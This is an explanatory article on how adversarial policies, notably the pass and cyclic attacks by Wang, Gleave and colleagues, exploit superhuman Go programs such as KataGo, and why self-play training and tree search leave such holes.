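# Why self-play reinforcement learning and tree search leave exploitable holes in game agents

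## How does a self-play Go program learn and choose its moves?

Go is a two-player board game from East Asia. Computer programs played it at the level of strong amateurs for years, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo's successors no longer use human game records. They learn by self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays against itself, adjusts a neural network to the outcomes of those games, and plays again with the adjusted network. The method also works for chess and shogi, and in Go it has produced programs that are much stronger than the best humans in ordinary play.

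The same programs have large holes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, running at superhuman settings. The attackers lose to human amateurs. Explaining how a program can be both so strong and so fragile requires a few rules of Go and some detail on how the program trains and searches.

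### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19×19 grid cross. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a *group*, and a stone with no such neighbours is a group of one. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, which all its stones share. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*.

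Computer Go mostly uses a very short rule set, *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014). After placing a stone, a player first removes any enemy groups without liberties and then any of their own. A player may therefore place a stone on a point with no liberties if it captures something. If it captures nothing, the stone itself comes off the board, which players call suicide.

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes* (larger enclosed spaces can also serve as eyes). To capture a group with only one eye, the opponent fills all the outside liberties and then plays into the eye, taking the last liberty. This fails against a group with two eyes because a stone in either eye leaves the group a liberty in the other. Players call a group *alive* if it has two eyes or can always make them, and *dead* if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does.

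When two neighbouring enemy groups both lack two eyes, they enter a capturing race, in which each player tries to fill the other's liberties first. In simple races, players can predict the winner by counting liberties. If each group has four, the player to move wins. If one has four and the other five, the group with four is lost whoever moves first. A player who miscounts can lose a very large group that looked safe a few moves earlier.

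After some captures of a single stone, the opponent could immediately recapture and restore the previous position, and the players could repeat this forever. The *ko* rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first move elsewhere, usually making a threat the opponent must answer. Tromp and Taylor's broader *superko* rule bars any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

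Either player may pass at any turn, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to their stones. White usually receives a bonus, called *komi*, for moving second, and a half-point in the komi prevents ties. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Programs normally skip this step, so every stone left on the board counts. If the game ends before a player captures a hopeless enemy stone inside their territory, the empty points around it count for neither player because they reach both colours.

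As a partial remedy, KataGo's self-play rules do not require it to capture stones stranded inside the territory of a *pass-alive* group, which is a group the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's published rules also end a self-play game as soon as every point belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory. Wang and colleagues ran their matches under these modified Tromp-Taylor rules, with a komi of 6.5 points.

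### The AlphaZero training loop

KataGo follows a recipe from DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a program called AlphaZero that starts from random play and receives only the rules of the game. At its centre is one neural network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

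Here $s$ is the board position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The *policy head* produces $\mathbf{p}$, a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The *value head* produces $v$, a number from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win) that estimates the result of the game from position $s$.

Training begins with random parameters, and the program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search, which uses both heads to look ahead and returns a second list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the other side does the same with the same network, and so on until the game ends and the rules fix the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position in the game now comes with two targets, the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the final result $z$. The training software takes such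 positions in large batches and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value head. If the network gave a position $v = 0.9$ and the player then lost, the error is $(-1 - 0.9)^2 = 3.61$, whereas an estimate of 0 would have given an error of 1. Because the same kind of position can lead to wins in some games and losses in others, the estimate that minimises this term is the average result in the program's games against itself.

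The second term, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the policy head's, summed over all moves $a$. It is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so minimising it trains the policy head to imitate the search. The last term, in which $c$ is a small constant, penalises large parameters and keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

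The updated network then plays the next games. A search with a better network returns better move probabilities, which become the next training targets. The policy head therefore learns from a search that the network itself guides, and the only information from outside this loop is the final result of each game.

Two details affect what the loop can discover. The program adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes examines moves to which the network gave low probability. AlphaZero also always plays with its latest network, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo Zero replaced the self-play network only when a new version won 55 per cent of its games against the old one.

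Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. After eight hours of training in Go, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The fully trained program won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### What happens in one visit of the search

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible continuations. It grows the tree by repeatedly descending from the root, and each descent is called a *visit*.

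A visit begins with selection. At each position on the way down the tree, the search favours moves that have led to good values so far, have a high *prior* (the probability from the policy head), and have received few visits relative to that prior. On the opponent's turns, it applies the same preferences from the opponent's side. The discussion of search gives the exact formula, which matters for some failures.

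Selection continues until the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds the position, and the network's value head estimates the result while its policy head assigns priors to the possible next moves. If the game is already over, the actual result replaces the estimate. Backup then carries the value up to the root and updates the running average at every position along the path. The next selection uses the updated averages and may follow a different path.

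When the visits run out, the program either plays the most visited move at the root or picks one at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. With a budget of one visit per move, the tree contains only the root and the program plays directly from its policy head, which Go programmers call playing without search. A larger budget lets the program look further ahead, but nearly every value in the tree still comes from the same value head.

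### What KataGo adds

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, aimed to reduce the computation needed for AlphaZero's training method. The first main training run of Wu's program, KataGo, took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

KataGo's value head gives separate probabilities for winning and losing, and training scores them with cross-entropy, weighted by 1.5, instead of AlphaZero's squared error. If the network assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the result that occurred, the penalty is about 6.9, whereas AlphaZero's squared error can never exceed 4. KataGo's training therefore gives confident mistakes a large penalty, provided that the positions that cause them occur in its games.

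Wu also changed the network. Both programs use convolutional networks, which process the board through small windows, mostly 3×3 points, so information from distant points has to travel through many layers. *Global pooling* lets some of that information reach every point in fewer layers. At a few places in the network, KataGo takes the average and the maximum of certain signals over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. This helps with ko, where a threat in one corner can decide a fight in another, but an average or a maximum cannot show how particular stones connect.

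Other additions give the network more to learn from. A game yields only one result, so after a loss the network has to "guess" (Wu's word) which part of the position caused it. KataGo therefore also predicts who will own each point at the end and the final score margin. If it misjudges a corner, the ownership error appears in that corner. KataGo also predicts the opponent's next reply, but uses that prediction only in training.

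Finally, the input contains some precomputed Go knowledge. It marks stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, pass-alive areas, and stones that the opponent can capture in a *ladder*, a sequence in which every escape leads to another atari and which can run across the whole board. Groups with more than three liberties get no liberty mark, so the network has to infer from the stones themselves whether a group has four liberties or fourteen.

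Wu measured each component's contribution by repeating about two days of training without it. The table shows how many times as much training was needed to reach a given strength when that component was removed.

| Component removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and small endgame optimisations | 1.55× |
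| Mixing full searches with fast ones | 1.37× |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration, with its traces pruned from the policy target | 1.25× |

KataGo mixes full and quick searches because its value head needs many games to learn from, while its policy head needs deep searches to imitate. It searches fully on a quarter of its turns, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, and quickly on the rest, with 100 visits at first and 200 later. Only the fully searched turns enter the training set. All the figures in the table measure ordinary playing strength, not how KataGo performs against an opponent trying to exploit it.

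### How strong KataGo is

Most of the attacks in the literature target the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Wang and colleagues estimate that it took at least 15,881 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor, and they assessed its strength in two ways. On the online Go server KGS, a slightly weaker version playing without search ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player. The authors also built a chain of matches between programs that ends at ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The chain gives the 2022 network without search an Elo rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten games for every one lost.)

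Search quickly raises the program's estimated rating. With 8 visits per move, the rating is 3063, within the world's top 500, and beyond 128 visits the program is superhuman. At 512 visits, its rating is about 4500, compared with 3845 for the best human at the time.

These numbers are rough because people play less seriously on KGS than in tournaments, and the chain of matches extrapolates from 1,600 visits to 80,000. The paper's main text describes the network without search as "competitive with top professionals", which is more than its detailed estimates support. More importantly, the Elo calculation assumes that strength is transitive, so that a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but the attacks violate it.

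### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure for the worst case. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set it out for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $\pi_i$ be the agent's policy when it plays colour $i$, and let $v_i(\pi_i, \sigma)$ be its expected result against an opponent with policy $\sigma$, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The *game value* is the result that perfect play guarantees:

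$$v_i^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} v_i(\pi, \sigma)$$

The *best response* $b(\pi_i)$ is the opponent policy that holds this particular agent to its lowest expected result. The agent's shortfall with colour $i$ is then

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

and its *exploitability* is the average of the shortfalls for Black and White. The two game values cancel, because whatever perfect play guarantees to one colour it denies to the other. What remains is the average result of the best response over the two colours. An unexploitable agent scores 0. An agent that some opponent can beat every time with either colour scores 1, the maximum.

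A win rate against ordinary opponents does not measure exploitability. It averages over the moves those opponents happen to make, while exploitability depends on the opponent that would beat the agent by the most, which the agent may never have played. Even a near-perfect opponent can fail to exploit a weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and matched it against a near-perfect strategy with an exploitability of about 0.00001. The strategy won, but by only 30 per cent of what a best response would have won, because it was not designed to target the agent's particular errors and missed most of them.

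In small games a computer can find the best response exactly by going through every state, but Go has around $10^{170}$ states, which is too many. Researchers instead hold the agent fixed, as a *victim*, and train an *adversary* only to beat it with legal moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies because a fixed victim behaves like part of the environment. The best response does at least as well as any adversary, so the adversary's result is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. For example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that plays each colour in half its games and wins 75 per cent overall scores an average of 0.5, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.5.

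A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent has no exploitable faults. When Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against their own chess version of AlphaZero, they could exploit an agent trained for 50,000 steps but not agents trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that the adversary, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The later agents may have been sounder, or the attack may have been too weak to find their faults.

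Exploitability alone is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious sequence of moves and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs, which Wang and colleagues did for KataGo. Wang and colleagues also wanted adversaries that beat KataGo but lose to players KataGo beats, a pattern called *non-transitivity*. A win by such an adversary indicates a specific weakness in KataGo, since the adversary is not better at Go overall.

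## What holes have been found, and how do we know they are real blind spots?

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker the access that anyone with a copy of KataGo has. It can show KataGo's network any position and read the outputs, but it cannot see the network's parameters. With this access they found two holes in the strongest KataGo network of 2022. In the *pass attack*, KataGo passes while it is behind on points, and the game ends. In the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and leaves it undefended until the adversary captures it. (Later tests on a retrained KataGo turned up a non-cyclic weakness as well, the "gift attack" of *Positional adversarial training*.)

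### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary's training method, called *victim-play*, follows the AlphaZero loop, except that the adversary plays every game against the frozen victim, KataGo, instead of a copy of itself. The adversary's network trains only on positions where the adversary is to move, because also training on the victim's turns would teach the policy head to imitate KataGo.

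The adversary also needs a different search. Ordinary MCTS uses the same network to choose moves for both sides, which suits self-play, but an adversary that searched this way would prepare for replies that KataGo never makes. The attack instead uses *adversarial MCTS*, which selects moves as usual on the adversary's turns but samples the victim's moves from the victim's own policy head. If KataGo's policy head gives a bad move a 95 per cent probability in some position, about 95 of every 100 visits to that position will follow the bad move, and the adversary learns how much it can gain by steering the game there.

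The averages that guide the search change too. For a move that leads to position $c$, the search computes

$$\bar V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where the sums run over all positions in the tree from $c$ onwards. $\hat V(x)$ is the adversary's own estimate of position $x$, or the actual result if the game is over. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game has ended, and 0 if the victim is to move. The average therefore ignores the adversary's estimates for the kind of position that its training leaves out.

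This search closely models a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates a victim that searches. A *recursive* version runs a complete search for the victim every time the victim is to move in the tree. It is much more accurate, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. The adversary used the non-recursive version in training and in most of its matches, with 600 visits per move.

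The adversary's network starts with random parameters. Copying KataGo's parameters would have broken the access rule, and a random start was also expected to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. The network is also small. It has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

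An adversary that starts as a random network loses almost every game against a strong victim, and Timbers and colleagues suspected that this was why their attacks on chess agents failed. KataGo's additional training targets, such as the ownership of each point, let the adversary learn even from a lost game. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of networks from earlier stages of KataGo's training, which its developers publish. The adversary began against a weak network and moved on to the next when it won more than half its games. For the cyclic attack, it played eleven networks without search, then played the last of them with search raised in steps to 131,072 visits per move. At most of these steps, it needed a win rate of 75 per cent to move on.

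### The pass attack

The first adversary took 20.4 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search.

The adversary's games look absurd to a Go player. It secures one corner and lets KataGo take nearly everything else, but leaves a few stones scattered in KataGo's area that a human would call dead. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the board is scored with the stray stones still on it. The empty points in the corner count for the adversary, but those in KataGo's area touch stones of both colours and count for neither player, so the adversary wins. KataGo could have won easily by capturing the stray stones before passing.

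The authors examined 250 games to see how KataGo's network evaluated these positions. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5 per cent chance of winning, and it predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chances at 98.6 per cent, very close to its actual win rate of 98.8 per cent, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. The authors conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because such games are so unlike its self-play games.

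Some readers suspected that KataGo had only been following human custom, under which it would have won. KataGo has optional settings for friendlier play with people, including one that encourages it to pass when a game is nearly over, but these were off in the games it lost. Its network also receives the rules in force as input, and it had trained on the rules used in those games. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated that they made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent counting rule sets that differ only in details such as self-capture and ko. Still, the hole matters only where a computer scores the board without removing dead stones.

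A little search mostly stops this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent. The recursive search raised it again to 88 per cent, but at 16 visits even that version won only 8 per cent of games, and from 32 visits the attack failed altogether. Search probably helps because two passes end the game, so a shallow search can reach the actual result and use it instead of the value head's wrong estimate.

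Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that lets the victim pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory (the area around groups that the opponent could never capture). The rule also forbids moves inside that territory, so the victim can't fill its own eyes there. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended victim. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play: the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

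The rule created a smaller hole. In a *seki*, opposing groups share liberties and whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. A player with no other useful move should pass, but KataGo with the rule cannot, so it has to play there and loses stones. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters, learned to set up such positions, but it lost to KataGo without the rule. Any later attack therefore had to be tested against the undefended program too.

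The attack that Timbers and colleagues found on DeepMind's AlphaZero may be similar to the pass attack. Their Go adversary won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 visits. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the KataGo work for a general audience, one reader thought an early description of the AlphaZero attack, as a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passes, resembled the pass attack. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the KataGo paper, thought it was at least different from the cyclic attack, because the board in a published example did not look like the result of a large capture. Both views are hard to check without full game records.

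### How the cyclic attack emerged

The researchers restarted the adversary's training against the defended victim, and for some time it seemed to have failed. Gleave recalled that they considered cancelling the run and continued only because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, sampled games from throughout the training run to see how the strategy had developed. At first the adversary beat weak networks with no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it reliably beat the full-strength network when that network played without search. It won by getting the victim to form one huge group with few liberties and surrounding that group with kos and single stones in atari. The victim often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and lost both on the next move. Only some of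 these groups were rings. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against victims that searched. It began to beat those victims consistently near the end of the 545 million steps, when it had learned to set traps that took more moves to complete.

### One game, move by move

Pelrine also annotated a typical game for the paper. According to the *Game analysis* page on the project's website, the adversary had trained for 498 million steps and played White with 600 visits per move, while the defended KataGo played Black with 1,600.

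White's opening is poor. By move 9, KataGo estimates its own winning chances at above 90 per cent, and a strong human would also have a large advantage with Black.

At move 20, the adversary, playing White, begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group has a shape called a *square four*, which players normally count as dead, and the adversary builds one in game after game. Elsewhere it stays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and KataGo, playing Black, gains influence in the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't respond to moves in an area where it is already strong.

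At move 74, White starts to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds Black's stones in the top left. Those stones form a closed loop around White's small group. This cyclic group is now cut off from the rest of Black's stones, and White's stones are closing around it from outside.

Black can still save the group with any of several simple moves, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks anyone of KataGo's normal strength would find such a move at once, and someone who had played for a few months might. At move 189, Black plays elsewhere. (The commentary attributes this move to the adversary, but the odd-numbered moves belong to Black, the victim, and the diagram's caption gives the point where the victim should have played.) After that, Black cannot save the group. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

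In such games, KataGo usually gives itself more than a 99 per cent chance of winning until very late, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game against KataGo with 4,096 visits, however, a ko fight made the estimate swing repeatedly. It was 91 per cent at move 248 and below 1 per cent at KataGo's next turn. It was above 99 per cent at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266, back at 99 per cent at move 268 and below 1 per cent at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the group. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

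### How often it works

When KataGo played without search, the finished adversary won all 1,000 games against the undefended version and all 1,048 against the defended one. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than any human, the adversary still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the undefended version and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 against the defended one. Because it beats both versions, the adversary does not depend on the passing rule. It also wins most games at much higher visit counts.

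Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, but only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's number. Most of the compute went to the victim's search in the last part of the curriculum. A version trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute already won 94 per cent of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary risks nearly the whole board to make one capture. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, it wins by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses twice, by 155.5 and 231.5. Pelrine looked at ten games the adversary lost at an earlier stage of training and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but played elsewhere, sometimes because its low-compute model of KataGo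 predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group. Those moves do not show that KataGo had recognised the danger, since they were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning.

### Telling a blind spot from stronger play

The adversary could also have a high win rate against KataGo because it is better at Go, so Wang and colleagues checked for non-transitivity by looking for players who lose to KataGo but beat the adversary.

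Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, was one. According to *Human games*, also on the project's website, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, and the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The cyclic adversary then spent a month on the Go server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at around 17 *kyu*, a novice's rank. Kyu grades are for weaker players and count down to 1 as a player improves, after which the *dan* grades for stronger players count up.

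In these matches, the adversary's search used KataGo's policy head to predict its human opponents' replies, so it was preparing for the wrong opponent. The authors doubt that a better model of human play would have changed the results much, because the adversary also does badly against some older versions of KataGo. The annotated game supports this view, since the adversary was playing the program it had trained to beat, and its opening was still bad enough that it would have given a human opponent a large advantage.

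Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more visits did not help. This also fits the blind-spot explanation, because a larger search should have helped the adversary if it were winning by reading further ahead than KataGo.

Not every strange style of play beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple attackers by hand, including one that played random legal moves near the edge and one that mirrored KataGo's moves across the diagonal. None worked well against the defended network, even when it played without search, but the undefended network, playing Black without search, lost 45 per cent of its games to the edge player. Most of the simple attackers' wins came from White's komi after KataGo had passed too early. The cyclic attack requires a particular plan, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used it in the years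 that professionals and amateurs had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it.

### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman open-source programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). *Transfer*, the project's page on these matches, lists search budgets of up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

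Pelrine had more success. He is a 6-dan player who would normally have no chance against these programs. After studying the adversary's games, he carried out the attack without computer help. He begins with a small group that the program will try to surround. Once the program's stones form a ring around the group, he surrounds the ring from outside and makes its capture certain before the program defends it. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo was using a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, probably at least as strong as the 2022 network.

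He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. On KGS he played JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a top professional would beat practically any opponent, human or computer.

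Pelrine won by learning a plan and adapting it to different programs and starting positions, so the adversary had not merely memorised a sequence of moves that KataGo happens to answer badly. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, and *Vision transformer* reports that Golaxy is also vulnerable.

The adversary won only 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1 per cent against another Go program, which might suggest that the fault is peculiar to KataGo. Tony Wang answered this objection by calculating how strong an ordinary player with such a score would be. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would have an Elo rating of about 3245, within the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so matching the adversary's score against it should require at least the skill of a top professional.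 Ordinary skill cannot explain the adversary's wins, because it loses to beginners. It won those games with the cyclic attack.

In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Wu attributes the low rates to the adversary overfitting to KataGo. In his view, all the neural-network Go programs of the time badly misjudged the same final positions, but they differ in which move they prefer when several are almost equally good. These differences matter because the adversary spends most of the game in a lost position, and its opponent can disrupt the plan by accident. The adversary learned in training which disruptive moves KataGo tends not to play, but other programs have different tendencies. Wu also noticed that the adversary often gives up a winning position and has to win it back. KataGo rarely punishes these errors, so the adversary never learned to avoid them.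 A different program may find the right reply by chance, without judging the ring correctly. Human attackers, he observed, usually remove such chances once they are winning.

Wu based this on watching games, not on a controlled test, but the results against old KataGo networks are consistent with it. As the adversary improved against the full-strength network, its win rate against one very early and weak network fell. From the games, Pelrine judged that the early network was no better at recognizing the trap than the full-strength one. Pelrine's explanation was that it made many cautious defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring.

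## Does self-play lead to play that cannot be exploited?

In self-play, an agent always faces an opponent of its own strength. A weakness should make it lose games, and training should then remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found the easy exploits in KataGo already. Mathematics also supports this expectation, because under certain conditions an agent that keeps improving against its past opponents approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching to another. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. AlphaZero-style training breaks most of the conditions, and researchers disagree about how much that matters in Go.

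### Answering the latest opponent or the average one

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the choice of opponent matters. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the only unexploitable strategy is to choose at random, with a probability of one third for each option.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent starts with rock, and each new version learns the best answer to the one before it. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, but the agent never becomes harder to exploit. It cycles through the same three moves, and each version has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

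*Fictitious play*, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, avoids this by answering the average of all past opponents. If $\sigma_t$ is the strategy in round $t$, the average after $n$ rounds and the next strategy are

$$\bar\sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sigma_t, \qquad \sigma_{n+1} = \arg\max_{\sigma} v(\sigma, \bar\sigma_n)$$

where $v(\sigma, \bar\sigma_n)$ is the expected result of $\sigma$ against that average. After one round of rock, the best answer is paper. After one rock and one paper, it is still paper, which beats rock and draws with itself. Once the history holds one rock and three papers, scissors is better, and the agent switches. The table continues the calculation, with the agent keeping its last choice when two are equally good.

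| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 325 | 351 | 324 | 0.026 |

The agent's choices keep changing. It plays three papers in a row, then six scissors, then nine rocks, and the runs keep getting longer. The version from round 1,000 plays scissors, and an opponent who knew this would beat it every time with rock. Only the average of its choices over all rounds becomes hard to exploit, so the agent has to play that average, for instance by picking one of its past versions at random before each game.

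In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that answers only its latest opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and its average over the cycle happens to match the unexploitable mixture of a third each. If a win with rock counts double, the unexploitable mixture is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The agent still cycles through the three options equally, so an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point per game against its average. Fictitious play approaches the correct mixture in this game too.

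The guarantee applies to finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In every round, the learner must find an exact best response to an opponent that represents all earlier rounds, and the final player must use the average of the strategies learned. AlphaZero trains only against its latest network. Each training step moves the network slightly towards the result of a search, which is far from a best response. After training, the program plays with its last network rather than a mixture of all its networks.

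Some programs train against older versions of themselves. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, drew 80 per cent of its opponents from its latest version and 20 per cent from earlier ones. Human players still found ways to exploit it. Training against older versions does not expose a program to strategies that none of those versions used.

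### Why Go should be easier

Rock-paper-scissors requires randomness because both players choose at the same time. In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, and the superko rule ensures that the game ends, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. A strategy that makes one fixed, correct move in each position cannot be exploited, and it does not need to choose moves at random.

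Exact improvement would find this strategy even if the agent played only against its latest version. Suppose that in each round the agent works out, for every position, how the game would end after each possible move if both sides then continued with its current strategy. It then switches to the move with the best result. After one round, it plays correctly wherever the game is one move from its end. After two rounds, it also plays correctly one move earlier, because it now evaluates the final moves correctly. Each further round extends correct play back another move until it covers the whole game, so the agent does not cycle through the same strategies.

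This argument holds only if the improvement is exact and happens at every position. KataGo cannot come close to meeting either condition. The 2022 network trained on about 57 million self-play games, which contain roughly ten billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. The network has to generalise to the rest from positions it has seen. This works very well in ordinary games, but there is no proof that it must work everywhere.

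Self-play can also fail to correct an error because the network rarely plays the moves that would expose it. Suppose White can choose a strange move to which Black has one good reply and one losing reply. If the value head rates the strange move as bad for White, White almost never plays it in self-play, so the network gets very little practice at Black's reply. The policy head may prefer the losing reply, in which case the strange move wins against this network, even though White's estimate would be correct against a perfect opponent. An adversary that trains against the frozen network starts without that estimate, so it can try the move and discover that it wins.

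Approximate improvement also causes errors in positions that the agent does visit. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win, and an exact solver can check every move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used a solver to check 60 complete self-play games by AlphaZero agents from three training runs. The agents played strongly but repeatedly strayed from the winning line, and the result under perfect play swung between a win, a draw and a loss. The value head's error fell to a low level but kept spiking throughout training. Connect Four is tiny compared with Go, so the size of the game does not explain the agents' mistakes.

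### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

Wang and colleagues, citing David Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), note that self-play may fail to converge in games where strategies beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that this problem shrinks as players get better. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height stands for general strength and whose width stands for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where players of similar strength have many different styles. It narrows towards perfect play, where results depend mostly on skill, and also at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

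Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on their own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up in a table which number is supposed to win, and the player with the other number deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof doesn't show whether strong players form cycles.

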